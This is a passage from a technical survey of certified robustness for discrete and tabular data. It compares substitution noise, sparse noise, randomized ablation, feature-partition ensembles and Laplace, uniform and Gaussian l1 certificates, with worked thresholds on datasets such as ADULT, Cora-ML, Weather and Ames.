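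Their solution is to choose *a* as a whole number of hundredths, multiply all the probabilities by a common factor, and compute with large integers. The only remaining division is in the last, partly filled region, and they replace it with a search that rounds up. Overestimating the threshold in this way may lose a few certificates but cannot produce a false one.

In the five-category example, a = 8/20 and b = 3/20, so every probability for three changes is a whole number of 8,000ths. The full regions contribute 6,785 at the original row and 3,240 at the altered one. Reaching half, or 4,000, at the altered row takes another 760. These come from the next region, where outcomes are 3/8 as likely at the original row as at the altered one, so they add 760 × 3/8 = 285 to the original row's total. The threshold is therefore exactly (6,785 + 285)/8,000 = 7,070/8,000.

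The integer calculation took about four days for each combination of a and r0 on ImageNet, but less than a second on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann, 2020) removed most of this computation by cancelling the unchanged coordinates, and reproduced the ImageNet certificates in 2.5 milliseconds. The number of categories, K, doesn't affect the running time, because a noisy value still has only three relevant states and K enters the calculation only through b.

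### How much the certificate leaves out

Lee and colleagues compared their certificates with an exhaustive search over all changes to one or two pixels, using MNIST images with every pixel set to black or white. Certified accuracy was 92.1% for one change, close to the 95.4% that the search found. For two changes, certified accuracy was 77.4%, while the search found 92.6%, so the network was much less fragile than the worst-case classifier.

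Adding Gaussian noise to 0-or-1 columns is an alternative, since an l2 radius of √r covers r flipped columns. If the model rounds each noisy number back to 0 or 1, the noise is equivalent to random substitution. But the Gaussian certificate is weaker because it must also hold for classifiers that use the unrounded numbers. For the same MNIST model, the average certified radius was 3.46 pixels with the discrete bound and 1.80 with the Gaussian bound.

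### Fields with different numbers of values

The canonical pair requires every field to have the same number of values, but fields in ADULT have from 2 values (sex) to 42 (native country). If a, the probability of keeping the original value, stays at 0.4, each wrong country has a probability of 0.015. Noisy copies of rows with different countries then overlap less, and the threshold for one change rises from 0.75 to 0.885.

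A certificate that covers a change to any one field has to use the worst field, which here is the one with the most values. For two changes, the worst pair is native country and education (16 values). The threshold for this pair is 0.980, compared with 0.85 when both fields have five values. The calculation is no harder. Each changed field still has three states, but the ratios differ between fields, so the analyst multiplies them instead of counting matches. Bojchevski and colleagues describe the same construction for groups of features with separate noise and separate budgets. The number of regions grows quickly with the number of groups, but ADULT has only eight categorical fields.

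The analyst can also choose a different value of a for each field. Keeping the country with probability 0.268 brings its one-change threshold back to 0.75, but nearly three quarters of the noisy copies then have the wrong country. The thresholds for larger budgets remain unequal. With a = 0.268, certifying two changes to fields with 42 values each requires a vote share of 0.929, well above 0.85.

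The problem is severe when a field has very many possible values. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, applied substitution noise to the words and word fragments of a prompt, with a = 0.9. With a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, a majority vote would need a share of about 0.999999 to withstand one change, and even a million unanimous votes cannot establish a share that high. Chen and colleagues obtained an average radius of about two by having their detector flag a prompt when its average score over noisy copies exceeded 0.000046. When they raised this limit to 0.1 or 0.5, the average radius fell to zero in the configurations they tested. The same difficulty arises in tables that include a postcode or merchant number, or that treat each distinct amount of money as a category. Grouping values into fewer categories lowers the required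 share, provided the model receives only the groups.

### Sparse data

Many datasets consist of yes-or-no columns that are nearly all 0. Flipping every column with the same probability ruins such data because it adds far too many 1s. Bojchevski and colleagues give the example of Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 scientific papers linked by citations. A flip probability of 0.01 would add about 79,000 random links, or 28 per paper, while the average paper has 6 links to begin with.

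Their sparsity-aware noise turns a 0 into a 1 with probability p₊ and a 1 into a 0 with probability p₋. They also split the adversary's budget into at most r_a additions and at most r_d deletions. Among the changed columns, let q be the number that the noise flips away from the original row. The likelihood ratio is

[p₊/(1 − p₋)]^(q − r_d) × [p₋/(1 − p₊)]^(q − r_a),

which depends on q alone. There are r_a + r_d + 1 regions, and when p₊ + p₋ is below 1 the ratio falls as q rises. The program can therefore visit the regions in order without sorting them. An ordinary l0 certificate for r changes follows from checking every split of r into additions and deletions.

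The experiment closest to tabular data used the words in the abstracts of Cora-ML papers. Each paper has 2,879 word columns, of which about 51 contain a 1. Bojchevski and colleagues trained a graph neural network to classify each paper from its own words and those of linked papers, then certified the model with a million noisy samples. The radii are averages over papers and count word changes anywhere in the network of papers.

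| Noise | Certified deletions | Certified additions |
|---|---|---|
| p₊ = p₋ = 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

With equal flipping, the flip probability could not go above 0.1 without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. A probability of 0.1 already adds to each paper about 283 words that aren't in its abstract.

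In the bottom row of the table, the noise only deletes words. If an attacker adds r_a words, a noisy copy of the altered data can also come from the original only if the noise deletes every added word, which has probability 0.8^r_a. This probability is 0.51 for three additions and 0.41 for four, so no vote share can certify four additions. Deletions have no such limit, because for two classes the vote share must exceed 1 − (0.8^r_d)/2, which approaches 1 as r_d grows but never reaches it.

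Certifying robustness to deletions may be more useful than certifying robustness to additions. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that attackers often find it easier to add links than to remove them. If the received network contains a few added links, deleting them restores the clean network, so a certificate for deletions covers it.

### What sparsity-aware noise does to a one-hot row

A one-hot row of ADULT is sparse too, with 8 ones and 94 zeros in its categorical columns. Changing one category is always one deletion and one addition, so r_a = r_d = 1. Working out the thresholds for three settings gives:

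| Noise | False 1s added, on average | True 1s lost, on average | Vote share needed for one changed category |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₊ = p₋ = 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99995 |
| p₊ = p₋ = 0.1 | 9.4 | 0.8 | 0.994 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 0.890 |

With equal flipping at 0.1, the noisy row has more false entries than true ones, and the threshold for one change is still 0.994. Unequal flipping (sparse noise) lowers it to 0.890, close to the 0.885 for substitution noise with a = 0.4. Both erase 4.8 of the 8 true values on average, but substitution replaces each with a false value, while sparse noise mostly leaves a blank. Blanks may be easier for a model to handle. For two changes, however, the threshold is 0.995 with sparse noise and 0.980 with substitution.

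The separate budgets don't help with one-hot categories, because every change uses one unit of each. They suit genuine yes-or-no features, such as the flags in network traffic. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* also extends the noise to features with a common default value and many rarer ones, adding a third budget for changes from one rare value to another. Tests on real tables are scarce, and *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* leaves discrete noise for its flags to future work.

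### Impossible rows

Flipping one-hot columns independently can give a person two occupations or none. Replacing the whole categorical value avoids this but can still produce impossible combinations, such as a husband who has never married. The certificate is still valid in both cases because the proof holds for any base classifier, but accuracy falls because the model votes on rows unlike any real person's.

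Discarding the impossible copies and counting votes among the rest can make the certificate false. For example, ADULT's occupation field has 15 values, and with a = 0.3 and b = 0.05, the threshold for one change is 0.75. Suppose a filter keeps only noisy copies with the occupation "Adm-clerical" or "Exec-managerial", and the model predicts a low income for clerks and a high one for managers. For a clerk's row, the filter keeps 35% of the copies, and 30/35 of those, or 86%, vote for a low income, which seems to clear the 0.75 threshold. But changing the row's occupation to "Exec-managerial" lowers that share to 14% and changes the prediction.

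The error is in the denominator. The tight bound limits how much the probability of a fixed set of noisy rows can change, but the vote share among surviving copies also depends on how many survive, which can change with the row. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) analyse this problem for Gaussian noise in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. In one of their examples, a filter keeps only the copies on which the model is more than 90% confident. The usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at a distance of 0.10. They prove that the vote share among surviving copies alone can't guarantee any positive radius.

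Their correction leaves the filtered classifier unchanged and counts the discarded copies in the total. In the occupation example, low income then has 30% of all copies and high income 5%. This 25-point lead is below the 50 points that the overlap bound requires, so the clerk correctly gets no certificate. It is also sound to repair impossible copies with a fixed rule, such as changing "Husband" to "Not-in-family" whenever the marital status is "Never-married". The rule is applied after the noise and is the same for every row, so it counts as part of the base classifier. Both corrections also work for substitution noise, because neither relies on the shape of the Gaussian distribution.

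The replacement rule must not depend on the original row. Drawing only values compatible with a person's other fields would look more natural, but the noise distribution would then change from row to row, and the canonical pair would no longer represent every change. Chen and colleagues describe finding tight and tractable certificates for input-dependent noise as an open problem.

### Improvements since 2025

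The thresholds of Lee and colleagues are tight, so a better certificate needs more information about the model. Chen and colleagues use the fact that many base classifiers are deterministic, meaning they return a definite label for each noisy row. The greedy fill may assign a class 35/45 of the votes in a region, but a deterministic model must assign each noisy row wholly to the class or not at all.

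In a table with a single five-valued field and a = 0.4, a class predicted for the original value and two others has a vote share of 0.70. The next possible share is 0.85. If sampling shows that p is above 0.70, p must be at least 0.85, and the lowest possible share at the altered row is 0.60. The threshold for certification therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.70.

The improvement shrinks as noisy fields are added, because a deterministic model can then use the other fields to split a region almost as finely as the greedy fill does. Finding the exact worst case can also take exponential time, and Chen and colleagues computed all their reported certificates with the ordinary fill. The 2026 hybrid method of Delattre and colleagues likewise starts from the existing bound for discrete changes, and adds a way to combine discrete changes with numerical ones.

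## What changes when features are hidden instead of replaced?

Substitution noise mixes false values into a row without marking which ones are false. Randomized ablation hides most of the row instead. It picks k of the d features at random, passes them to the base classifier unchanged and marks the rest as hidden. The vote covers all possible choices of k features. Levine and Feizi designed and tested the method for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019), but their proof works for any kind of feature.

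### The chance of hiding every change

Suppose an adversary alters r0 features. If the noise hides all of them, the base classifier receives the same input as it would from the original row, so its vote stays the same. There are C(d, k) ways to choose the k visible features, and C(d − r0, k) of these leave out every altered one. The probability that at least one altered feature is visible is therefore

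Δ = 1 − C(d − r0, k) / C(d, k).

The overlap bound guarantees that the prediction stays the same if p > 0.5 + Δ. When one feature changes, Δ is k/d, the fraction of the row's features that are visible.

The formula uses only counts, not feature values, so it covers numerical and categorical features, whatever the size of the change. With ablation, a postcode needs the same vote share as a yes-or-no flag, whereas substitution noise required a higher share for fields with many possible values.

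To count changes by field, the operator must hide whole fields rather than encoded columns. All 15 one-hot columns for occupation, and any column computed from occupation, must be visible or hidden together. Otherwise a changed field would be visible more often than the formula assumes. If the operator hides ADULT's two education fields together, they count as one feature, so one unit of the budget covers a consistent change to both.

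### Hiding compared with replacing

Substitution noise is equivalent to hiding values and then filling the gaps at random. Suppose a five-valued field shows its true value with probability a = 0.4 and each other value with probability b = 0.15. We get the same noise by keeping the true value with probability 0.25 and otherwise drawing uniformly from all five values. The draw can also return the true value, which therefore appears with probability 0.25 + 0.75/5 = 0.4. Ablation that hides the field with probability 0.75 also keeps the true value with probability 0.25, but the model's input then shows whether the field was hidden.

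For one change, both kinds of noise require p > 0.75. For two changes, substitution requires p > 0.85, while hiding each field independently requires p > 0.5 + (1 − 0.75²), or about 0.938. Substitution has the lower threshold because random values make the noisy copies of two rows harder to tell apart. Hiding is therefore better for larger budgets only if the model is sufficiently more accurate on rows with hidden fields than on rows with substituted values.

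On images, hiding features gave larger certified radii than replacing them. Levine and Feizi compared median certified radii, where the median is the largest radius at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. On MNIST, their hiding method reached 8 pixels, while the substitution noise of Lee and colleagues reached 4. On ImageNet, the medians were 16 pixels for hiding and 1 for substitution, and that 1 covers only one of a pixel's three colour values.

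They also calculated how much information about the original each kind of noise preserves, assuming that every possible image is equally likely. At ImageNet's size, they set both methods to require a vote share of 0.596 to certify against one change. An image with hidden values then carries 116,168 bits about the original, compared with 50,590 for an image with substituted values. For the five-valued field, the same formula gives 0.58 bits with hiding and 0.15 with substitution.

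### Encoding hidden values and training the model

The code for a hidden feature should differ from the code for every real value. Levine and Feizi scale a pixel's brightness s to between 0 and 1 and encode it as the pair (s, 1 − s), which always sums to 1, so (0, 0) can stand for a hidden pixel. Numerical fields in a table can use the same code. A hidden category can be encoded as all zeros, because the one-hot code for a real category always contains exactly one 1. Encoding a hidden number as a single 0 would be a poor choice in ADULT, where many people have a capital gain of 0.

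A simpler option is to fill each gap with the feature's average in the training data. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, this lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The median radius fell from 8 to 7 on MNIST and stayed at 7 on CIFAR-10. The average shade of grey is rarely a real pixel value, so the network could still recognise most gaps. In a table, the fill-in value may also be a common real value. If the operator filled hidden weekly hours with 40, the model could not distinguish a gap from the clerk's real working week. The certificate would still be valid, since the fill-in value does not depend on the hidden one, but accuracy could fall.

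Levine and Feizi train the base classifier on ablated images that keep the same number of pixels, k, as the images it classifies in use. They chose new random pixels for each training batch, but the network still overfit. With 75 of the 1,024 pixels in each CIFAR-10 image visible, it labelled 99.3% of ablated training images correctly but only 74.1% of ablated test images.

A larger k makes the votes more accurate but raises the threshold for certification. On MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, the smoothed classifier was 32.3% accurate with 5 visible pixels. With 45, accuracy was 96.7% and the median radius reached its maximum of 8. With 100, accuracy rose to 98.8%, but the median radius fell to 4 because an altered pixel was visible more often. An attack on the 45-pixel model had to change a median of 31 pixels, far more than the median certified radius of 8.

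### A table with 14 columns

For ADULT's 14 features, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Visible features (k) | Possible subsets | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 4 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.571 | 0.643 | 0.714 | 0.786 |
| 2 | 91 | 0.643 | 0.775 | 0.896 | none |
| 3 | 364 | 0.714 | 0.896 | none | none |
| 4 | 1,001 | 0.786 | none | none | none |
| 7 | 3,432 | none | none | none | none |

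With k = 3, one altered feature is visible in 78 of the 364 subsets, so Δ = 0.214. Two altered features affect 144 subsets, which gives Δ = 0.396. Three affect 199 subsets, more than half, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify three changes. At k = 7, a single altered feature is visible in half of the subsets, and no certificate is possible.

There are only 364 subsets, so the operator can run the model on every one and compute the vote share exactly. This gives a derandomized certificate, with no chance of error if the base classifier is deterministic. With two classes, a class needs at least 261 of the 364 votes to withstand one change and 327 to withstand two. Sampling would take longer here. For a class with 270 votes, it would take about 2,600 random draws to establish the 261-vote threshold at an error rate of 0.001, even if the sample matched the true share. Enumeration is also practical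 for CREDIT, whose 20 features have 1,140 subsets of three. A table with 128 features, 45 of them visible, has more than 10³⁴ subsets, so sampling is the only option.

Running every subset also shows which features were visible in each vote, which allows a better certificate. Suppose 250 subsets, or 69%, vote that the clerk has a low income. That is too few to certify the prediction with the formula, which assumes that all 78 subsets containing the altered feature voted for the winner. The operator can now check this by counting how many of the 250 winning votes each feature was visible in. If no feature was visible in more than 67, changing any one feature leaves at least 183 votes for low income, still a majority, so the prediction is certified for r0 = 1. For r0 = 2, the operator repeats the count for each of the 91 pairs of features.

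*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) uses the same fact to locate altered features after an attack. An attacker can change the label only by changing the votes of feature groups that contain an altered feature. The paper uses this to prove a lower bound on how many altered features are among those its method reports as most important.

### What the tighter analysis gains

In ablation, a noisy copy that shows an altered feature can come from only one of the two rows, while a copy that shows none is equally likely to come from either. Uniform noise has the same structure, and its tight bound is also p − Δ. *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, apart from ties, no larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone. It also extends the certificate to predictions that list several likely classes,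 where its radius is within one feature of the best possible.

Their analysis slightly sharpens the condition for a single predicted class. Every exact vote share is a whole number of subsets divided by C(d, k), so we can round a sampled lower bound on the predicted class's share up to the next multiple of 1/C(d, k), and round an upper bound on the runner-up's share down. The predicted class wins if the difference between the rounded bounds exceeds 2Δ.

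Rounding makes almost no difference for images because they have so many subsets, and Jia and colleagues report a negligible effect on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also does little for two-class tables. With 364 subsets, the threshold for one change is exactly 260 votes, so rounding a bound at or below 260 up to a whole number never takes it past the threshold. Rounding can help when the number of subsets is odd, as with k = 2, but only by half a vote.

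The larger gain comes from estimating the vote shares of the winning class and the runner-up separately, which helps only when there are more than two classes. Levine and Feizi's standard procedure uses samples to find a lower bound on the winner's share and assigns the rest to the runner-up. With separate estimates, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.4% to 74.6% for one altered pixel and from 61.0% to 63.6% for five.

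### One vote for each group of columns

Ablation uses the same model for every possible subset of features. In feature partition aggregation, Hammoudeh and Lowd instead divide the features into T disjoint groups and train a separate submodel on each. The submodels vote, and the class with the most votes is the prediction.

Each feature belongs to one group, so altering it can change at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the certified radius is

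r0 = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 21 submodels and a vote of 15 to 6, the radius is 4. Four changes could make the vote 11 to 10, and a fifth could reverse it. No vote among T submodels can certify more than T/2 changes.

The submodels are fixed after training and each runs once, so the certificate requires no sampling and has no chance of error.

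Dividing ADULT's 14 features among seven submodels of two features each gives a radius of 3 for a unanimous vote, 2 for a vote of 6 to 1 and 1 for a vote of 5 to 2. Certifying r0 changes requires a vote share above 0.5 + r0/7. For two changes this threshold is 0.786, slightly above the 0.775 for ablation with k = 2. When each vote uses the same number of features, the partition's threshold is never lower than ablation's, because some ablation subsets can contain two altered features, which reduces the share of votes the adversary can affect. The partition can therefore certify more rows only if its submodels give the correct class a larger share of the vote.

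The half-gap radius is the largest that can be certified if changing one feature can switch its submodel's vote to any class. A real submodel may ignore some of its features, or switch its vote only after two of them change. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) applies this idea to attacks on training labels, where using knowledge of the individual classifiers gives a tighter certificate than assuming the worst case.

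### Run-off votes for three or more classes

With more than two classes, the half-gap rule ignores submodels that vote for a class in third place or lower. A run-off uses them by adding a second round between the two classes with the most votes, in which every submodel votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

Suppose nine submodels give class A four votes, B three and C two, with ties going to the earlier letter. A leads by one, so the ordinary radius is 0. If both submodels that chose C prefer A to B, A wins the second round by 6 to 3, and a single change can at most narrow that to 5 to 4.

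An attacker has two ways to defeat A:

- A rival can beat A in the second round. The rival also has to be among the top two in the first round, so the attacker needs enough changes to meet both conditions.
- Two rivals can both overtake A in the first round and keep it out of the second. Moving a vote from A to B reduces A's lead over B by two and its lead over C by one, and a short recursive calculation finds the fewest changes that erase both leads.

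A can withstand a certain number of changes on each of these two routes, and the certified radius is the smaller number. In the example, if the submodels that chose B all prefer A to C, the radius is 1. On images, run-offs raised Hammoudeh and Lowd's median radius from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST. With two classes, the second round repeats the first, so the run-off has no effect.

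### Altered training columns

An ablation certificate assumes that an attacker can change only the row being classified, not the trained model. A supplier who controls one column of a table could also alter that column in every training row. With a partition, only one submodel learns from that column, so the supplier can still change only one vote. The partition certificate therefore covers changes to training features, the row being classified, or both, even if the attacker alters every training row. A column altered in both places counts once.

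For this to hold, the groups must not depend on the altered data, and no preparation step may mix columns from different groups. The training labels must also be clean, because every submodel learns from all of them, so one false label could affect every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a version that also divides the training rows among the submodels, so that a false label reaches only one, but each submodel has less training data. In another version, every submodel receives its columns for all the rows but only some of the labels.

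### The Weather and Ames experiments

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested both methods on two tables. Weather has about three million training rows and 128 features, including date, time and location. The task is to predict temperature to within 3°C. Ames has 2,637 training rows of house sales in Ames, Iowa, and 352 features. The task is to predict the price to within 15%.

These are regression tasks, so the ensemble returns the median of its submodels' predictions. With 21 submodels, the median stays below the upper limit as long as at least 11 predictions do. Each limit can therefore be treated as a two-class vote, in which each prediction is either within the limit or beyond it. The certified radius is the smaller of the radii for the two limits.

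| | Single model, no certificate | Partition, boosted trees | Partition, linear models | Ablation, linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, accuracy | 92.6% | 76.1% | 76.2% | 75.2% |
| Weather, median radius | none | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ames, accuracy | 88.1% | 65.5% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| Ames, median radius | none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the main comparison, the partition leads ablation by 4 features to 1 on Weather and 3 to 1 on Ames, but the partition uses boosted trees and ablation uses linear models. Hammoudeh and Lowd used linear models for ablation because training on randomly hidden features does not suit boosted trees. When both methods use linear models, the partition's lead shrinks to 3 to 1 on Weather and 2 to 1 on Ames.

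The medians on Ames are also fragile. The test set has 293 rows, and the partition certified 147 as correct at a radius of 3. One row fewer would have lowered its median to 2. Ablation with 40 visible features certified 145 rows at a radius of 2, two short of the 147 needed for a median of 2. Certified accuracy gives a steadier comparison. At a radius of 1, the best partition reached 77.4% on Weather and 72.0% on Ames, while the best ablation settings reached 56.7% and 59.7%.

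Much of this lead comes from training a separate model for each group. With 21 submodels on Weather, each reading about six features, the ensemble is 76.1% accurate with trees and 67.1% with linear models. Ablation with six visible features is 47.2% accurate. A single linear model must give a feature the same weight regardless of which others are visible, whereas a submodel can fit its weights to its own group. A neural network could also adjust to which features are visible, so the experiments compare the partition with a weak form of ablation.

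The Ames radii probably count encoded columns rather than fields. The original table has about 80 variables, so encoding the categories must account for most of the 352 features. Random assignment can put two one-hot columns from the same field in different groups, so changing that field could change two votes. If the radii do count columns, a radius of 3 guarantees protection against only one changed category. Keeping each field's columns in one group would fix this.

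The partition certified one Weather prediction in 0.1 milliseconds, about 3,100 times faster than ablation with 100,000 samples, which took 0.31 seconds. On Ames it was about 1,100 times faster. Training 31 tree submodels on Weather took under five minutes, compared with almost an hour and a half for one ablation model. The difference in certification time would be much smaller for a table as small as ADULT, where ablation needs only 364 runs instead of 100,000 samples.

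### The number of submodels

More submodels allow a larger radius but leave each with fewer features. On Weather with boosted trees, certified accuracy was:

| Submodels | Features in each, about | Radius 0 | Radius 2 | Radius 4 | Radius 7 | Radius 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 85.3% | 62.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 12 | 82.5% | 67.6% | 39.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 21 | 6 | 76.1% | 64.7% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 0.9% |
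| 31 | 4 | 67.1% | 58.2% | 48.8% | 32.8% | 15.8% |
| 45 | 3 | 58.0% | 51.9% | 45.6% | 35.1% | 22.9% |
| 127 | 1 | 23.4% | 22.5% | 21.6% | 20.4% | 19.2% |
| Ablation, best setting at each radius | varies | 76.6% | 46.2% | 36.2% | 27.3% | 24.0% |
| Constant prediction | 0 | 21.9% | 21.9% | 21.9% | 21.9% | 21.9% |

The best number of submodels depends on the budget. Five submodels are the most accurate without an attack, but they can never certify more than two changes. Hammoudeh and Lowd's choice of 21 gives the largest median radius, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 4 is only 0.01 points above one half.

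The last row is for a model that predicts the median training temperature for every input. At a radius of 10, neither method does much better than this, and one submodel per feature does worse from a radius of 4 onwards. On Ames, the constant prediction is right for 31.4% of the houses. Only one of the partitions tested there matched this figure at a radius of 10. It had 101 submodels and was barely more accurate than the constant to begin with.

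### Lost interactions and the need for redundancy

Dividing the features lowers accuracy because no submodel can learn how features in different groups interact. Suppose a payment is suspicious when the card's country differs from the buyer's. Neither country is informative alone, so the submodels can't detect the mismatch if the two features are in different groups. If they are in the same group, one submodel can detect it, but that affects only one of the T votes. Ablation has a similar problem. When three of ADULT's 14 features are visible, any given pair appears together in only 12 of the 364 possible subsets, or 3.3%.

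How features are grouped therefore matters, but a good grouping is hard to choose in advance. On images, regularly spaced groups of pixels clearly beat random groups. On Weather, whose columns have no meaningful order, Hammoudeh and Lowd found no consistent advantage for regular spacing. Results varied from one random grouping to another. With 11 submodels, certified accuracy at a radius of 4 averaged 42.5% over ten trials, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

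Overlapping groups recover some of the interactions. In one test, Hammoudeh and Lowd put each feature in 11 groups and increased the number of submodels to match. Certified accuracy at a radius of 2 rose from 70.6% to 73.2%, and its standard deviation fell from 2.5 points to 0.9. At a radius of 5, however, certified accuracy fell from 19.4% to 17.5%. One altered feature can change 11 votes, and finding the exact radius becomes intractable in general, so Hammoudeh and Lowd use a lower bound that loosens as the radius grows.

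Using many feature subsets does not by itself provide a certificate. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) trains classifiers on distinct subsets, picks some of these classifiers at random for each prediction and adds up their class probabilities. The paper argues that an attacker then has to fool several independently trained classifiers. But distinct subsets can share features, so one altered feature may affect several classifiers, and the half-gap rule does not apply.

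Both ablation and partitioning work only if the table is redundant, meaning that many small groups of columns can each predict the right class on their own. Part of this requirement applies to every l0 certificate. If two rows belong to different classes and a classifier labels both correctly with a certified radius of r0, no third row can be within r0 changes of both. The two rows must therefore differ in at least 2·r0 + 1 features, which for r0 = 2 means at least five of ADULT's 14.

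## Which noise certifies a total shift in numerical features?

Ablation and partitioning count a numerical feature as changed no matter how far it moves. An l1 certificate uses the size of each shift, so it can cover small changes to many numbers at once. The standard method adds random noise to each number, and both the shape and size of the noise affect how large a shift the vote can withstand.

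### Laplace noise

Laplace noise of scale b has the density e^(−|t|/b)/(2b), which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. It is standard in differential privacy, a way to publish statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. The noise makes each published figure almost as likely with a person's record as without it.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to the features of a single input. Its network adds Laplace or Gaussian noise to the input or an inner layer and picks the label with the highest expected score. The noise must grow with the size of the attack and with the layer's sensitivity, the most its output can change per unit change in the input. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) gives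 the Laplace scale as the sensitivity divided by a privacy parameter. It also shows that noise added to protect the training data can provide some robustness.

When noise is added directly to the features, changing one feature by δ changes the density of any noisy value by a factor of at most e^(|δ|/b). The noise is independent across features, so these factors multiply. A total shift of r therefore changes the probability of any set of noisy rows by a factor of at most e^(r/b), however the adversary divides the shift among the features.

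The privacy-based certificate applies this limit to both classes. The winner's share falls to no less than p·e^(−r/b), the other share rises to no more than (1 − p)·e^(r/b), and the prediction holds as long as the first number is larger. For two classes, this gives

r < (b/2)·ln(p/(1 − p)).

But the two shares always add up to 1, so it is enough to keep the losing share below one half. The condition (1 − p)·e^(r/b) < 1/2 gives a larger radius:

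r < b·ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

At p = 0.9, the radius rises from 1.10b to 1.61b, and the increase approaches a factor of two as p approaches 1. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) credits the Laplace bound to Teng and others and proves that the radius is tight. Cullen and colleagues note that worst-case analysis has generally outperformed certificates based on differential privacy. For Laplace noise, the privacy limit was sharp enough, and the radius was smaller because the limit was applied twice.

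Suppose the operator divides ADULT's numerical features by their standard deviations and uses b = 0.5. A row with a vote share of 0.95 then has a certified radius of 1.15. That covers 12 extra working hours for the clerk (a shift of 1), but not 12 extra hours plus $7,385 more in capital gains (a shift of 2).

### Uniform noise

Uniform noise of half-width λ adds to each feature a random amount between −λ and λ, with every amount equally likely. The noisy copies of a row fill a square with sides of length 2λ if there are two features, or a d-dimensional cube if there are d. Changing the row moves the cube, and the overlap of the old and new cubes contains the noisy copies that could have come from either row.

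If the adversary moves feature i by δᵢ, the cubes overlap along that feature for a fraction 1 − |δᵢ|/(2λ) of their width. Multiplying these fractions gives the shared part of the volume, so the total variation distance is

Δ = 1 − (1 − |δ₁|/(2λ)) × … × (1 − |δ_d|/(2λ)).

This is never more than (|δ₁| + … + |δ_d|)/(2λ), or r/(2λ), and it equals r/(2λ) when a single feature takes the whole shift. With λ = 1 and a total shift of 0.5, Δ is 0.250 for one feature, 0.234 if two features share the shift equally and 0.224 if ten do. The worst case is therefore a shift in one feature. The overlap bound, which is tight for uniform noise, requires p − r/(2λ) > 1/2, so the certified radius is

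2λ(p − 1/2).

This formula doesn't depend on the number of features, so a table with 100 numerical columns needs the same vote share as a table with six, although the base classifier has to handle noise in all 100.

The radius also cannot exceed λ. Once one feature has moved by λ, half of the new cube lies outside the old one, and the classifier could assign every copy there to another class. Lee and colleagues, who derived the formula as an introduction to their work on discrete noise, called the radius "inadequate" for this reason. They also derived the l∞ radius, 2λ − 2λ(1.5 − p)^(1/d), which does depend on the number of features. For ADULT's six numerical features, λ = 1 and p = 0.9, it is 0.163. An adversary who moves all six equally can therefore shift the row by a total of 0.98 without changing the prediction, while the l1 radius, which covers the worst case, is 0.80.

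Uniform noise also limits the change in vote share to at most 1/(2λ) for each unit of l1 shift, whatever the base classifier. Brau and colleagues describe a similar limit for Gaussian noise, but it applies only after converting the vote share with Φ⁻¹. The converted share changes by at most 1/σ per unit.

### One formula for three kinds of noise

The Laplace, uniform and Gaussian radii are all special cases of a result by Yang and colleagues. The result applies when each feature receives independent noise with a density proportional to e^(−φ(t)), where φ is convex and symmetric about zero. For a vote share of p, the l1 radius is the value that the noise in one feature stays below with probability p. With Gaussian noise, for example, 90% of draws are below 1.28σ, so a vote share of 0.9 gives a radius of 1.28σ.

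A simple classifier shows why no larger radius is possible. Suppose the model predicts a low income whenever weekly hours are below a cutoff that is t above the clerk's real hours. The vote share for low income is the probability that the noise is less than t. If the clerk's hours rise by t, they reach the cutoff and the vote is tied. The harder part of the proof shows that no other classifier with the same vote share is more fragile, and that spreading the shift over several features doesn't help the adversary.

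Gaussian noise certifies the same radius in l1 as in l2, because a shift in one feature has the same length in both norms. An l1 radius of r, however, guarantees an l2 radius of only r/√d, or 0.41r for ADULT's six numerical features. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) therefore uses uniform noise to certify models in l1 and Gaussian noise to certify them in l2.

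### Equal variance, different radii

A fair comparison has to use noise of the same size. Uniform noise with λ = 1 has a variance of 1/3. Gaussian noise with that variance has σ = 0.577, and Laplace noise has b = 0.408. The formulas then give these l1 radii:

| Vote share p | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
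| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.34 | 1.60 |
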